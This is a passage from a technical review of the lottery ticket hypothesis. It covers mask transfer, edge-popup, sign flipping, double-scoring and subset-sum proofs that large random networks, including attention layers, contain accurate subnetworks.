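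These results seem to contradict Frankle and Carbin's control experiment, in which the starting values mattered. Different networks and training settings probably explain the disagreement. Frankle and Carbin's clearest results came from small networks or low learning rates. Su and colleagues used larger networks with a learning rate of 0.1, a combination for which the original method was already known to fail. They also did all their pruning in one step, though they report that repeated pruning hardly helped.

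Frankle and colleagues left open whether any method could pick out particular weights before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method that apparently can. Its masks for ResNet-20 consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially when very few weights remained. The masks also worked better with the original starting values than with new ones. The method kept a similar number of weights in each layer to other methods, so the gain probably came from its choice of individual weights. The earlier result therefore seems to reflect a weakness of the four methods rather than a general rule that the locations of the kept weights don't matter at the start.

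### Moving a mask to another network

A mask from one network usually works poorly in another with different random starting weights, possibly because neurons in the same position learn different roles. Suppose that after training, the first neuron in network A detects vertical edges and the second detects horizontal ones, and the mask keeps the connections that each needs. In network B, these roles may be swapped, so A's mask would give each neuron the connections meant for the other. Swapping the two neurons' entries in the mask, for both incoming and outgoing connections, would fix this.

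Adnan and colleagues tested the idea by fully training both dense networks and matching the neurons whose outputs on the training images were most alike. They rearranged A's mask to follow this matching, applied it to the weights B had after k passes through the data, and trained the resulting subnetwork. The table gives accuracies with 90% of the weights removed and k = 25.

| Network and images | A's mask in A | Aligned mask in B | Unaligned mask in B |
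|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.43 | 89.97 | 88.78 |
| ResNet20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.19 | 96.11 | 95.66 |
| ResNet20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 82.14 | 80.59 | 79.42 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.91 | 90.76 | 89.80 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 70.74 | 66.37 | 64.77 |

The aligned and unaligned masks remove the same number of weights from every layer, so the difference must come from which weights they remove. This is good evidence that a weight's location matters, but only in relation to what the surrounding neurons do.

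Alignment closed most of the gap for VGG11 and the wide ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, but only about a quarter of it on ImageNet. Adnan and colleagues suggest that the matching was less accurate on ImageNet. Finding the best match exactly is too hard, so they used an approximate search, and for ImageNet they ran it on only a small part of the training images. The search works better in wider networks, which is consistent with the results for ResNet20.

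The benefit almost vanished when B started from its untrained weights. For the standard ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, alignment raised accuracy only from 88.47% to 88.59%, and even A's own ticket reached only 89.45%. We would expect this from the stability experiments, because the alignment depends on the roles that B's neurons had at the end of one training run, and the neurons may end up with different roles when B is trained again from its untrained weights.

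The method does not save computation, because it requires training two dense networks before the sparse one. But its networks differ more from one another than repeated runs of a single ticket do. An ensemble of five reached 91.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than an ensemble of five runs of the original ticket, although its individual networks were less accurate than those runs.

### Random subsets of pretrained language models

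In some cases it hardly matters which weights are trained. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) took small language models already trained on large amounts of text, then trained only a random 1% of their weights further and froze the rest. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes correct ones more likely.

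The researchers trained only a random subset of the weights, trying 20 different subsets in each of two Qwen2.5 models, with about 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Nearly all the subsets matched or beat training every weight on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. Performance held up fairly well when as few as 0.05% of the weights were trained, but fell sharply at about 0.01%. Training only the first or last layer, with the same number of trainable weights, worked less well than training a random subset.

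Any two of the subsets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance for subsets of this size. Nearly all of them worked, which is more informative than the small overlap. Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model contains many tickets instead of one privileged set.

However, these are not tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because the other 99% of the weights stay in the network, frozen at their pretrained values. Training the random subset only adjusts a model that already works. A mask that set the frozen weights to zero would destroy that model. The result is therefore little evidence on whether a network with random weights contains a good sparse subnetwork.

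Adewuyi and colleagues propose that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behaviour only slightly, and in few independent directions. They estimate about 44 such directions for the smaller model on the sorting task. If each direction involves small changes to many weights, almost any large random subset of weights can produce nearly the same change in behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the point at which training fails. At 0.01%, the smaller model still has about 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times the estimated number of directions.

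The sparse runs also needed learning rates at least a hundred times higher than ordinary training, and they collapsed more often. All the experiments used small models from one family, so larger models or harder tasks might require a more careful choice of weights.

### How much the hypothesis explains

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the lottery ticket hypothesis as an example of a striking effect that rarely matters in practice. Nobody has found an efficient and reliable way to identify tickets before training, and the usual method is very sensitive to training settings. Even if someone did, current hardware might not run such sparse networks much faster.

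They distinguish explanations of a single curiosity from theories that improve the understanding of deep learning more broadly. By that standard, they think the hypothesis has been useful mainly through its influence on other work. They credit it with shaping ideas about how sparsity affects training and with encouraging methods that treat a small share of the weights as especially important, including some for rounding weights and for fine-tuning large models efficiently.

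Jeffares and van der Schaar also write that the evidence strongly suggests the hypothesis holds broadly, which seems too strong a claim for its original form. The theoretical work they cite proves that large enough random networks contain accurate subnetworks, but not that a ResNet's sparse subnetwork will match the full network when trained from its original random weights. In the larger networks that Frankle and colleagues tested, the evidence supports only the version with rewinding. Jeffares and van der Schaar also quote a 2023 interview in which Frankle advised against further research on lottery tickets but said the original paper still had lessons for how to study neural networks.

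## Finding subnetworks that work without weight training

A lottery ticket still has to be trained. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues found masks that made a random network useful without training its weights. Later papers call such subnetworks strong lottery tickets.

The discovery came from studying the weights that pruning removes, which lottery ticket experiments set to zero. When Zhou and colleagues froze them at their random starting values instead, the subnetworks usually trained less well. A weight that ends training near zero has often been moving towards zero, so setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction. Masking would then be partly a form of training, and a mask might improve a network even if its weights were never trained.

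Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying masks from trained networks to the untrained weights. Keeping the weights that were largest after training raised accuracy on MNIST from the 10% expected from guessing to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights that also ended training with their original sign raised it to about 80%, and gave 24% on CIFAR-10. When all the surviving weights in a layer were set to the same magnitude, with their original signs, accuracy reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. They named these masks supermasks.

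Such a mask still depends on a trained network, so they next learned masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of being switched on and drew a new random mask at every step. SGD adjusted the probabilities but not the weights. Scaling up a layer's weights to make up for the missing ones also helped, for example by doubling them when half were off. The table gives the best accuracy at any level of pruning, in per cent, for networks whose weights all had the same magnitude within a layer.

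| Network and images | Mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with scaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3 | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Conv2, CIFAR-10 | 37.4 | 66.3 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Conv4, CIFAR-10 | 39.7 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Conv6, CIFAR-10 | 41.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

### Edge-popup

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random sampling limited this method. Sampling almost never produces the same mask twice in a large network, so the gradients are noisy. Their algorithm, edge-popup, leaves the weights unchanged and trains a score for each one. In each layer, it keeps a fixed share of the weights, those with the highest scores.

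The selection has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was. Edge-popup gets around this with a straight-through estimator. It applies the mask as usual when computing the output, but when computing gradients it treats each mask entry as if it were the score itself. For a weight w on a connection that brings the input z to a neuron with total I, the update is

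s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · z

where s is the score, α the learning rate and L the loss. The product w · z is what the connection adds to the total, or would add if it were switched on. The score rises if that contribution would reduce the loss. Weights that are switched off also get updates, so they can return to the network.

Take a layer with a single output neuron, the weights (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and the input (1, 3, 2, 0), and keep half of the weights. With the scores below, the first and third weights are on, and the total is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the correct output is −0.2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5 and ∂L/∂I is 1. With α = 0.1, one update gives:

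| Weight | w · z | Old score | New score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | on | on |
| −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | off | on |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | on | off |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | off | off |

The second weight replaces the third, the total becomes −0.6, and the loss falls to 0.08.

Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap always lowers the loss on the current batch if it changes the neuron's total only slightly. The entering weight's score has risen more than the leaving weight's, so the swap moves the total in the direction that reduces the loss. In the example, the total moved by 1.4 and overshot its target. If the correct output had been 0.5, the same swap would have happened after three updates and raised the loss from 0.045 to 0.605. The condition is easier to meet in a real layer, where each neuron has hundreds of inputs and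 one swap has less effect on the total.

One doubt about LaPerm is that it relies on temporary new weight values to find its order. Edge-popup avoids this because every connection has either its initial value or zero at every step, so all the gradients come from subnetworks of the random network. Its scores also accumulate small changes until a swap happens, whereas LaPerm's synchronisation erases them. But edge-popup still requires a full training run by gradient descent, with one trainable number per weight.

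### A random network that matched ResNet-34

In their largest experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues used edge-popup on ImageNet and kept 30% of the weights in each layer. They either drew the starting weights from the He normal distribution or set every weight in a layer to the He standard deviation with a random sign. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy when trained | Weights kept by the mask | Masked, normal values | Masked, constant magnitude |
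|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 76.1 | 7.6 million | 61.71 | 68.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 78.1 | 20.6 million | 67.95 | 73.3 |

The masked Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34 with slightly fewer active weights, but the algorithm had to choose them from a random network more than three times the size of ResNet-34. Training the weights of the same Wide ResNet-50 raised accuracy by almost five more points. The batch-normalisation scales and shifts stayed at 1 and 0, so the masked network's accuracy did not depend on learning them.

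Giving the weights a constant magnitude added more than five points. One likely reason is that about 38% of normally distributed weights lie within half a standard deviation of zero. Those weights have little effect whether they are on or off, so there are fewer useful weights to select with the mask. Reordering seems to work better with varied magnitudes, since Zhong and colleagues calculated that a neuron has more capacity with normally distributed values than with values of +1 and −1.

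On CIFAR-10, edge-popup worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. For a layer of n weights, it is about 2^n at 50%, 2^(0.88n) at 30% or 70%, and 2^(0.47n) at 10% or 90%. Wider networks also did better with the same number of weights kept. In a wide enough Conv6, the subnetwork was as accurate as the full network with trained weights.

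### Flipping signs

A connection's sign can be learned in the same way as its presence. In *Training highly effective connectivities within neural networks*, Ivan and Florian (2020) gave each fixed random weight a trainable number t. In one version, the weight is on when t is positive and off otherwise, so no one has to decide in advance how many weights each layer keeps. In the other, every weight stays on, but its sign flips when t is negative. The accuracies below are in per cent.

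| Method | LeNet, MNIST | Conv2 | Conv4 | Conv6 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | 97.96 | 69.41 | 76.04 | 79.68 | 90.45 |
| Switching weights off | 98.05 | 68.71 | 74.68 | 78.22 | 87.47 |
| Flipping signs | 98.14 | 68.94 | 75.54 | 79.93 | 87.85 |

The last four networks classified CIFAR-10 images. Each figure is the highest test accuracy reached during training, averaged over five runs, which slightly overstates the accuracy of all three methods. Flipping signs was about as accurate as ordinary training in the small networks but almost three percentage points less accurate in ResNet-18.

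Ivan and Florian suggest that flipping the signs of weights works because it can imitate removing connections. If two active paths from an input to an output have equal strength and opposite signs, their contributions cancel, as if both paths were missing.

They also showed that a network can learn without adjusting the magnitudes of its weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant multiplies every final output by that constant, so the class with the highest output stays the same. If all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude, it can therefore be set to 1, and everything the network has learned is in the signs. This result goes further than the ResNet50 experiments of Gadhikar and colleagues, though the networks were much smaller. In those experiments, learned signs were enough to start from, but the magnitudes still needed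 training.

Flipping the signs of such weights is almost permutation training, except that a permutation cannot change how many weights have each sign.

LeNet could learn when all its weights had the same positive value. It reached 95% accuracy on MNIST with about 65% of them switched off, compared with 85.5% and 78% for LaPerm in two smaller networks with a single shared value. When Ivan and Florian penalised the removal of weights, LeNet with random signs reached 96.8% after losing fewer than 8% of its weights.

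### Networks that work with almost any shared weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, built their networks from scratch instead of looking for them inside a larger random one. All connections in a network share one weight. The search starts with small networks that have no hidden neurons, then modifies the best ones by inserting a neuron, adding a connection or changing an activation function. The search tests each network with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and favours networks with a high average score and few connections.

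In one simulated task, a controller must swing up a pole attached to a cart and keep it balanced. The best network from the search scored 515 when all its connections shared one random weight, 723 with the best shared weight and 932 after each weight was trained separately. An ordinary network scored 7, 8 and 918 under the same three conditions. On MNIST, a network with 1,849 connections averaged 82.0% accuracy with a random shared weight and 94.2% with individually trained weights.

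The networks still depend on their weights being alike. When Gaier and Ha gave each connection its own random weight, the score on the pole task fell to 57. They had first tried to evolve networks that could cope with separate random weights, and at one point seemed to have succeeded, but only because a bug had given every connection the same value.

A mask from edge-popup, by contrast, fits one particular set of random weights. Gaier and Ha's networks also learned which activation functions to use, including sine waves, steps and bell curves, so their performance does not come from the pattern of connections alone.

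### Searching without gradients

Edge-popup needs gradients even though it never changes a weight. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Schönberger, Zorn and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a genetic algorithm that tests whole masks, starting with 100 random ones. In each generation, the algorithm combines pairs of masks, flips single entries in some of them, adds a few new random masks and keeps the best 100. It ranks the masks by accuracy or loss and breaks ties in favour of the sparser one.

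The genetic search found better masks than edge-popup in three toy tasks of classifying points on a plane. On 8-by-8-pixel images of the ten handwritten digits, it reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for edge-popup and 98.1% for ordinary training. The search is the purest test of whether trying out subnetworks is enough to find a good one, but it was already falling behind with a mask of only 5,550 entries.

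One of the comparisons was probably unfair to edge-popup. In a task with two concentric rings of points, edge-popup did no better than guessing when the starting weights were normal or of constant magnitude. Schönberger and colleagues did not determine the cause. Networks with these starting weights usually have no biases. A ReLU network without biases gives the same class to every point in a given direction from the centre, so no mask can make it separate the inner ring from the outer one. Edge-popup did better when the network had random biases.

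### Double-scoring

Users of edge-popup have to choose how many weights to keep in each layer. Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same share in every layer, which may not be the best choice. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) calculate that even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of these per-layer counts.

Their method gives each layer as many dummy scores as it has weights. It ranks the real and dummy scores together and turns on the weights whose scores are in the top half. Suppose a layer has four weights with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and four dummies with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The top four scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so two weights are on. If training raises the third weight's score from 0.2 to 0.6, it replaces the dummy at 0.5 in the top four, and three weights are on. The number of weights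 that are on in each layer can therefore change during training.

Every mask is still possible, because dummies can fill any places in the top half that the weights leave empty. Training is not guaranteed to find the best mask, however. The dummies don't affect the network's output, so their scores receive no gradient and act as fixed thresholds for the real scores.

Christopherson and colleagues tested the method on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, using 5,000 training images and a network with about 334,000 weights. To get sparser networks, they kept less than half of the combined scores. Below, "requested" is the share of these scores that the method drops, and "achieved" is the share of weights actually switched off.

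| Method | Requested sparsity | Achieved sparsity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-popup | 50% | 50.0% | 84.0% |
| Double-scoring | 50% | 47.6% | 84.1% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 90.0% | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 90% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| Double-scoring | 95% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

Double-scoring looks much better than edge-popup at the same requested sparsity, but it keeps more weights. When both methods switch off 90%, they tie, at 78.0% against 77.7%. We should expect this because keeping 5% of twice as many scores leaves room for 10% of the weights, and the achieved sparsity of 90.0% means that real weights took practically all of those places. The dummies therefore had almost no influence, and the method had become edge-popup with 10% of the weights kept. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the two methods also performed about equally at matched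 sparsity, with 46.7% against 46.2% in one comparison and 41.8% against 42.8% in the other.

Double-scoring's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. Edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%, depending on the share of weights kept in the whole network and in single layers. That range includes settings that kept only 1% of the weights, so it exaggerates how hard edge-popup is to tune. Double-scoring averaged 80.1% and varied by less than 0.2 points between random starts. Ivan and Florian's rule of keeping every weight with a positive t also lets each layer find its own share, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

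A subnetwork that works before training has little advantage afterwards. When Christopherson and colleagues trained the surviving weights at 90% sparsity, the subnetworks found by edge-popup reached 82.9% accuracy and randomly chosen ones reached 83.0%, although the random ones had started near chance.

### Storing a picture as a mask

As with permutation training, the random weights don't need to be stored, because a short seed can regenerate them. Only the seed and the mask are needed. The mask for Wide ResNet-50 takes at most 69 million bits, or about 9 megabytes, while ResNet-34's trained weights take 87 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each.

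*LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such subnetworks to compress images. Some existing methods train a small network to reproduce a single picture and store its weights, which typically take over 13 bits each. LotteryCodec instead stores a mask over a random network, at no more than one bit per weight, and a set of codes specific to the picture. On one collection of photographs, it used up to 9.8% less data than VTM, the reference software for a modern video standard, at equal quality.

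LotteryCodec trains both its codes and a second small network that processes them, so its performance does not come from the random network alone. In a more direct test on ten photographs, Wu and colleagues replaced only the trained image-generating network in C3, an existing compression method, with a masked random one. With four hidden layers, the replacement matched the original once the layers were more than 64 neurons wide.

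### Transformers and larger models

Masks can also make a transformer with random weights translate. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) generated random weights for one layer and reused them throughout the network, with a different mask each time. They chose the masks with edge-popup's scoring method and kept half of the weights. This worked about as well as giving every layer its own random weights. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

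| Model | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Masked random layer, random embeddings | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masked random layer, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same, twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Fully trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |

Shen and colleagues took their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, from transformers already trained on the same translation tasks, so the highest scores do not come from random weights alone. When the embeddings were random too, the masked network reached 85% of the trained network's score translating from German to English but only 63% from English to German, where the dataset was far larger.

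They also tried masked versions of RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text, and gave them the trained model's embeddings. The wider version reached 84% of the trained RoBERTa-base's accuracy at recognising questions with the same meaning, and 92% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The 84% is less impressive than it sounds because that task has only two possible answers.

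*Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a way to mask image transformers with random weights, tested on CIFAR-10. The method multiplies each weight by a gate between 0 and 1, adds random noise to the gates during training and penalises the expected number of open gates. By the end, each gate is fully open or closed. The transformer Swin-T reached 80% accuracy with half its weights removed, compared with 87.26% for a fully trained one. A larger transformer, ViT-base, reached 76% with 90% removed. The translation results came five years earlier, although Tsayag and Lindenbaum present theirs as the first strong lottery tickets in transformers.

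With Wide ResNet-50, the gates reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 90.5% of the weights. Tsayag and Lindenbaum state that edge-popup removes only 50% at the same accuracy, citing Ramanujan and colleagues. But Ramanujan and colleagues tested that network on ImageNet and used smaller ones for CIFAR-10, so the source of the 50% figure is unclear.

ViT-base has about 86 million weights, while today's leading language models have many billions. Christopherson and colleagues left large models and transformers for later work because they lacked the computing power. The search takes a lot of computing power because the random network has to be larger than the trained one it is meant to match, and every weight in it needs a score. To match ResNet-34, edge-popup had to train 69 million scores instead of 21.8 million weights.

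## Why large random networks contain good subnetworks

Edge-popup found accurate subnetworks in a few random networks. Proofs published since 2020 show that a large enough random network contains, with high probability, close copies of every smaller network of a given shape as subnetworks. Most of the proofs rely on a fact about sums of random numbers.

### Hitting a target with a sum

Suppose we have six random numbers between −1 and 1,

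0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.71, 0.44, −0.09

and want to get as close as possible to 0.25. The closest single number is 0.18, which misses by 0.07. A sum of four of them misses by only 0.01:

0.62 − 0.71 + 0.44 − 0.09 = 0.26

Six numbers have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. Twenty numbers have over a million subsets, and the gaps between the subset sums near zero are typically a few millionths.

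The task of finding a subset with a given sum is the subset sum problem. George Lueker proved in 1998 that a short list of random numbers is enough to hit any target in a range. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, state the result for n numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If

n ≥ C · log(2 / min(ε, δ))

for a certain constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 has a subset whose sum is within ε of it. The same list works for all the targets.

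If we could use only one number at a time, an error of 0.01 would take roughly a hundred random numbers, and an error of one millionth roughly a million. With subsets, the same improvement in accuracy only triples the number we need.

Lueker's proof tracks the share of targets that the first t numbers can reach. When a new number X is added, a target z is reachable if z or z − X was already reachable. Each new number therefore adds a copy of the reachable targets shifted by X, and at first most of the targets in that copy are new. *Revisiting the Random Subset Sum problem* (2022) simplifies the proof with a method from the study of how rumours spread.

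*A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) carries out this analysis for whole numbers. If a share p of the targets is reachable, the next number raises that share by at least about p(1 − p)/4 on average. A small share therefore grows by about 25% or more with each added number. Once most targets are reachable, the unreachable share shrinks by nearly a quarter with each added number.

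### Replacing one weight with a block of random ones

A weight w in the target network takes an input x and adds wx to a neuron's total. To imitate this weight, we can put a layer of random ReLU neurons between the input and that total. A hidden neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b adds b · ReLU(ax), which equals abx when a and x have the same sign and zero otherwise.

Positive and negative inputs therefore use different hidden neurons, and each group needs a subset whose products ab add up to w. Suppose the target weight is 0.25, and six hidden neurons with positive incoming weights have the products listed above. Keeping the first, fourth, fifth and sixth gives 0.26x for every positive x. The neurons with negative incoming weights might have a subset whose products add up to 0.24. The block then turns an input of 0.5 into 0.13 instead of 0.125, and −0.5 into −0.12 instead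 of −0.125.

Products of two uniform random numbers are not uniform, because small products are more common. Lueker's result still applies, with a larger constant, because it requires only that some fixed share of the draws behave like uniform ones. Normally distributed weights also meet this requirement.

Approximating one target weight to within ε takes a block of hidden neurons whose size is proportional to log(1/ε). A target neuron with d inputs needs d of these blocks. The errors in its d weights can add up, so each block must be accurate to within ε/d, which brings the total width to about d · log(d/ε).

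A layer of d neurons has d² weights but needs only d blocks, one for each input. All the weights on one input can share a block because each neuron in the next layer has its own random connections to the block's hidden neurons and can keep a different subset of them. Pensia and colleagues therefore use the mask on the incoming weights only to separate the blocks, and approximate each of the d² weights by choosing which outgoing weights to keep.

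This construction replaces each layer of the target with two random layers. For a target with l layers of d neurons, the random network needs 2l layers and a width of about

C · d · log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the random network then contains an approximation of every such target, accurate to within ε on every input vector of length at most 1. The targets' weight matrices must never lengthen a vector they multiply, which stops errors from growing as they pass through the layers.

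Pensia and colleagues tested the arithmetic on a trained MNIST network with 397,000 weights and 97.19% accuracy. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used an optimisation program to find the subset whose sum was closest to the weight. Replacing the weights with these sums left the network's accuracy unchanged. The subsets contained about 3.7 million random numbers, or about nine per weight, and finding them took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Each weight had its own list of numbers, so the test did not involve shared blocks.

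### From polynomial to logarithmic width

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first proof in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For each target weight, they looked for one hidden neuron for positive inputs and one for negative inputs that already had nearly the right weights, instead of adding up subsets. The resulting subnetwork has only a constant factor more weights than the target, but neurons that match this closely are rare, so the random network has to be enormous.

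Two papers reduced this width to a logarithmic factor within months. The table leaves out constants and minor terms.

| Proof | Random weights | Width needed | Conditions on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | Uniform | d⁵l²/ε² | Layers never lengthen their input; no weight above 1/√d |
| Orseau and colleagues | Hyperbolic | d² · log(dl/ε) | Layers never lengthen their input, or a larger width |
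| Pensia and colleagues | Uniform, normal and others | d · log(dl/ε) | Layers never lengthen their input |

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, built each target weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters and eighths. They drew the random weights from a hyperbolic distribution, with probability density proportional to 1/|w|. A weight is then equally likely to fall in the ranges 0.44 to 0.67, 0.30 to 0.44, 0.20 to 0.30 and so on, each two-thirds the size of the one before.

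A simple rule chooses the subset from one random number per range. It goes through the ranges from largest to smallest, subtracting each number from the remainder of the target if that remainder exceeds the top of the number's range. For a target of 0.7, the rule might subtract 0.5, then 0.15, then 0.03, which leaves 0.02. After eight ranges, the remainder is at most (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. Each further range reduces this limit by a third, so the number of pieces needed to get within ε of the target grows with log(1/ε).

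Orseau and colleagues compared the bounds for a target with ten layers of 100 neurons and an error and failure probability of 0.01. The first proof required up to 2 × 10¹⁵ hidden neurons per target weight. Theirs required 630, or 2,450 if the target's layers could lengthen their input. They suspected that uniform weights would work about as well but could not prove it. Pensia and colleagues independently proved this with Lueker's theorem, and they also removed a factor of d from the width by sharing blocks.

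#### Why the logarithm is nearly the best possible

Pensia and colleagues also showed that much smaller random networks cannot work, by counting masks. Consider targets that multiply their input by a d-by-d matrix. One can choose at least (1/2ε)^(d²) such matrices that all differ from one another by more than 2ε. No subnetwork can be within ε of two of them, so the random network needs about as many masks as there are matrices. With one hidden layer of s neurons, it has 2sd weights and 2^(2sd) masks, which gives roughly

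s ≥ (d/2) · log₂(1/2ε)

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 280 hidden neurons. The limit holds for any distribution of random weights. It matches the upper bound up to logarithmic terms in the width, but only for networks with a fixed number of layers. It is an open question how far depth could reduce the required size.

Even the logarithmic bound requires a larger network than was needed in practice. A random Wide ResNet-50, which has only about three times as many weights as ResNet-34, contained a masked subnetwork as accurate as a trained ResNet-34. The bound is larger because the theorem requires one random network to contain a subnetwork for every possible target, accurate on every input, while the experiment needed only one subnetwork that classified one set of photographs well.

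### The price of a sparser subnetwork

Most subsets of a list contain about half of its numbers, so subnetworks built from unrestricted subset sums keep a constant share of the random weights. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that this fits poorly with the original idea of a lottery ticket as a sparse subnetwork.

They therefore studied subset sums that use exactly k of the n numbers. A sufficient condition for hitting a given target with at least some fixed probability is

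n ≥ c · log₂(k/ε) / H(k/n)

where c is a constant of at least 1 and H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). The product n · H(k/n) is roughly the logarithm of the number of subsets of size k, so the condition requires there to be enough subsets for the desired accuracy. With c = 1 and an error of one millionth, it gives:

| Numbers used in the sum (k) | Random numbers needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 370,000 |
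| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | about 70 |
| Half of them | about 24 |

The first proof relied on single neurons that happened to have suitable weights, as in the top row, while Pensia and colleagues allowed sums like those in the bottom row. Natale and colleagues cover the cases in between and prove that their trade-off between the sparsity of the subnetwork and the size of the random network is essentially the best possible. Using a few numbers per sum is enough to avoid most of the extra size. Very sparse subnetworks also exist, but only inside much larger random networks.

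Removing individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, which ordinary processors can't easily exploit. Removing whole neurons makes the matrices smaller, but it is a much weaker way to build a network. *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (Ferré, Giroire and colleagues, 2026) considers the simplest useful target, a single ReLU neuron with d inputs and no bias. If individual weights can be removed, about d · log(d/ε) random hidden neurons are enough to approximate the target to within an error of ε. If only whole neurons can be removed, the number needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

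As the input moves along a line, the graph of the target neuron's output has one bend, where the ReLU switches on. Every random neuron that stays in the network adds another bend, at a point set by all its incoming weights together. To match the target, one of these bends has to fall almost exactly where the target's does, and the others have to cancel.

The difference matters most in deep networks, where errors accumulate and each layer has to be very accurate. Making the error ten times smaller requires ten times as many neurons if the mask can only keep or remove whole neurons, but only a fixed number of extra neurons per input if it can choose single weights. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) proves that good subnetworks also exist in an intermediate case, where weights are removed in regular patterns,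 but the random network has to be larger by a polynomial factor.

### Convolutions and attention

The early theorems covered only fully connected networks, while most of the experiments used convolutional ones. *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) extended the existence proof to convolutional networks and to residual ones such as ResNets, whose layers also pass their inputs on unchanged. The proof works for almost any activation function. Another construction by Burkholz needs only l + 1 random layers instead of 2l, but the network must be wider.

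Transformers posed a different problem. In an attention layer, the score that determines how strongly one word draws on another is

xᵀ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · y

up to a scaling factor, where x and y represent the two words and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. A mask on one random matrix cannot imitate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry can only keep its random value or become zero. The earlier proofs avoided this by using two random layers for every target layer, but an attention layer has no room for an extra layer between x and W_Q.

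Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that attention already contains the extra matrix the proof needs. The score depends only on the product W_Q · W_Kᵀ, so the target is effectively one matrix, and the random network has two matrices to approximate it. The value and output matrices also appear only as a product, so the proof can use the same block construction without adding layers. For word representations with d entries and H attention heads (copies of the mechanism that work in parallel), the random layer needs a hidden dimension of about d · log(H · d^(3/2)/ε) in each head, regardless of the length of the text.

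They extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only those without normalisation layers, so it doesn't cover most transformers in practical use. In a small synthetic task, the error of the masked attention layer fell roughly as 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden dimension, so it halved with about every 12 extra dimensions. Stacking more layers increased the error, but it still fell at about the same rate as n grew.

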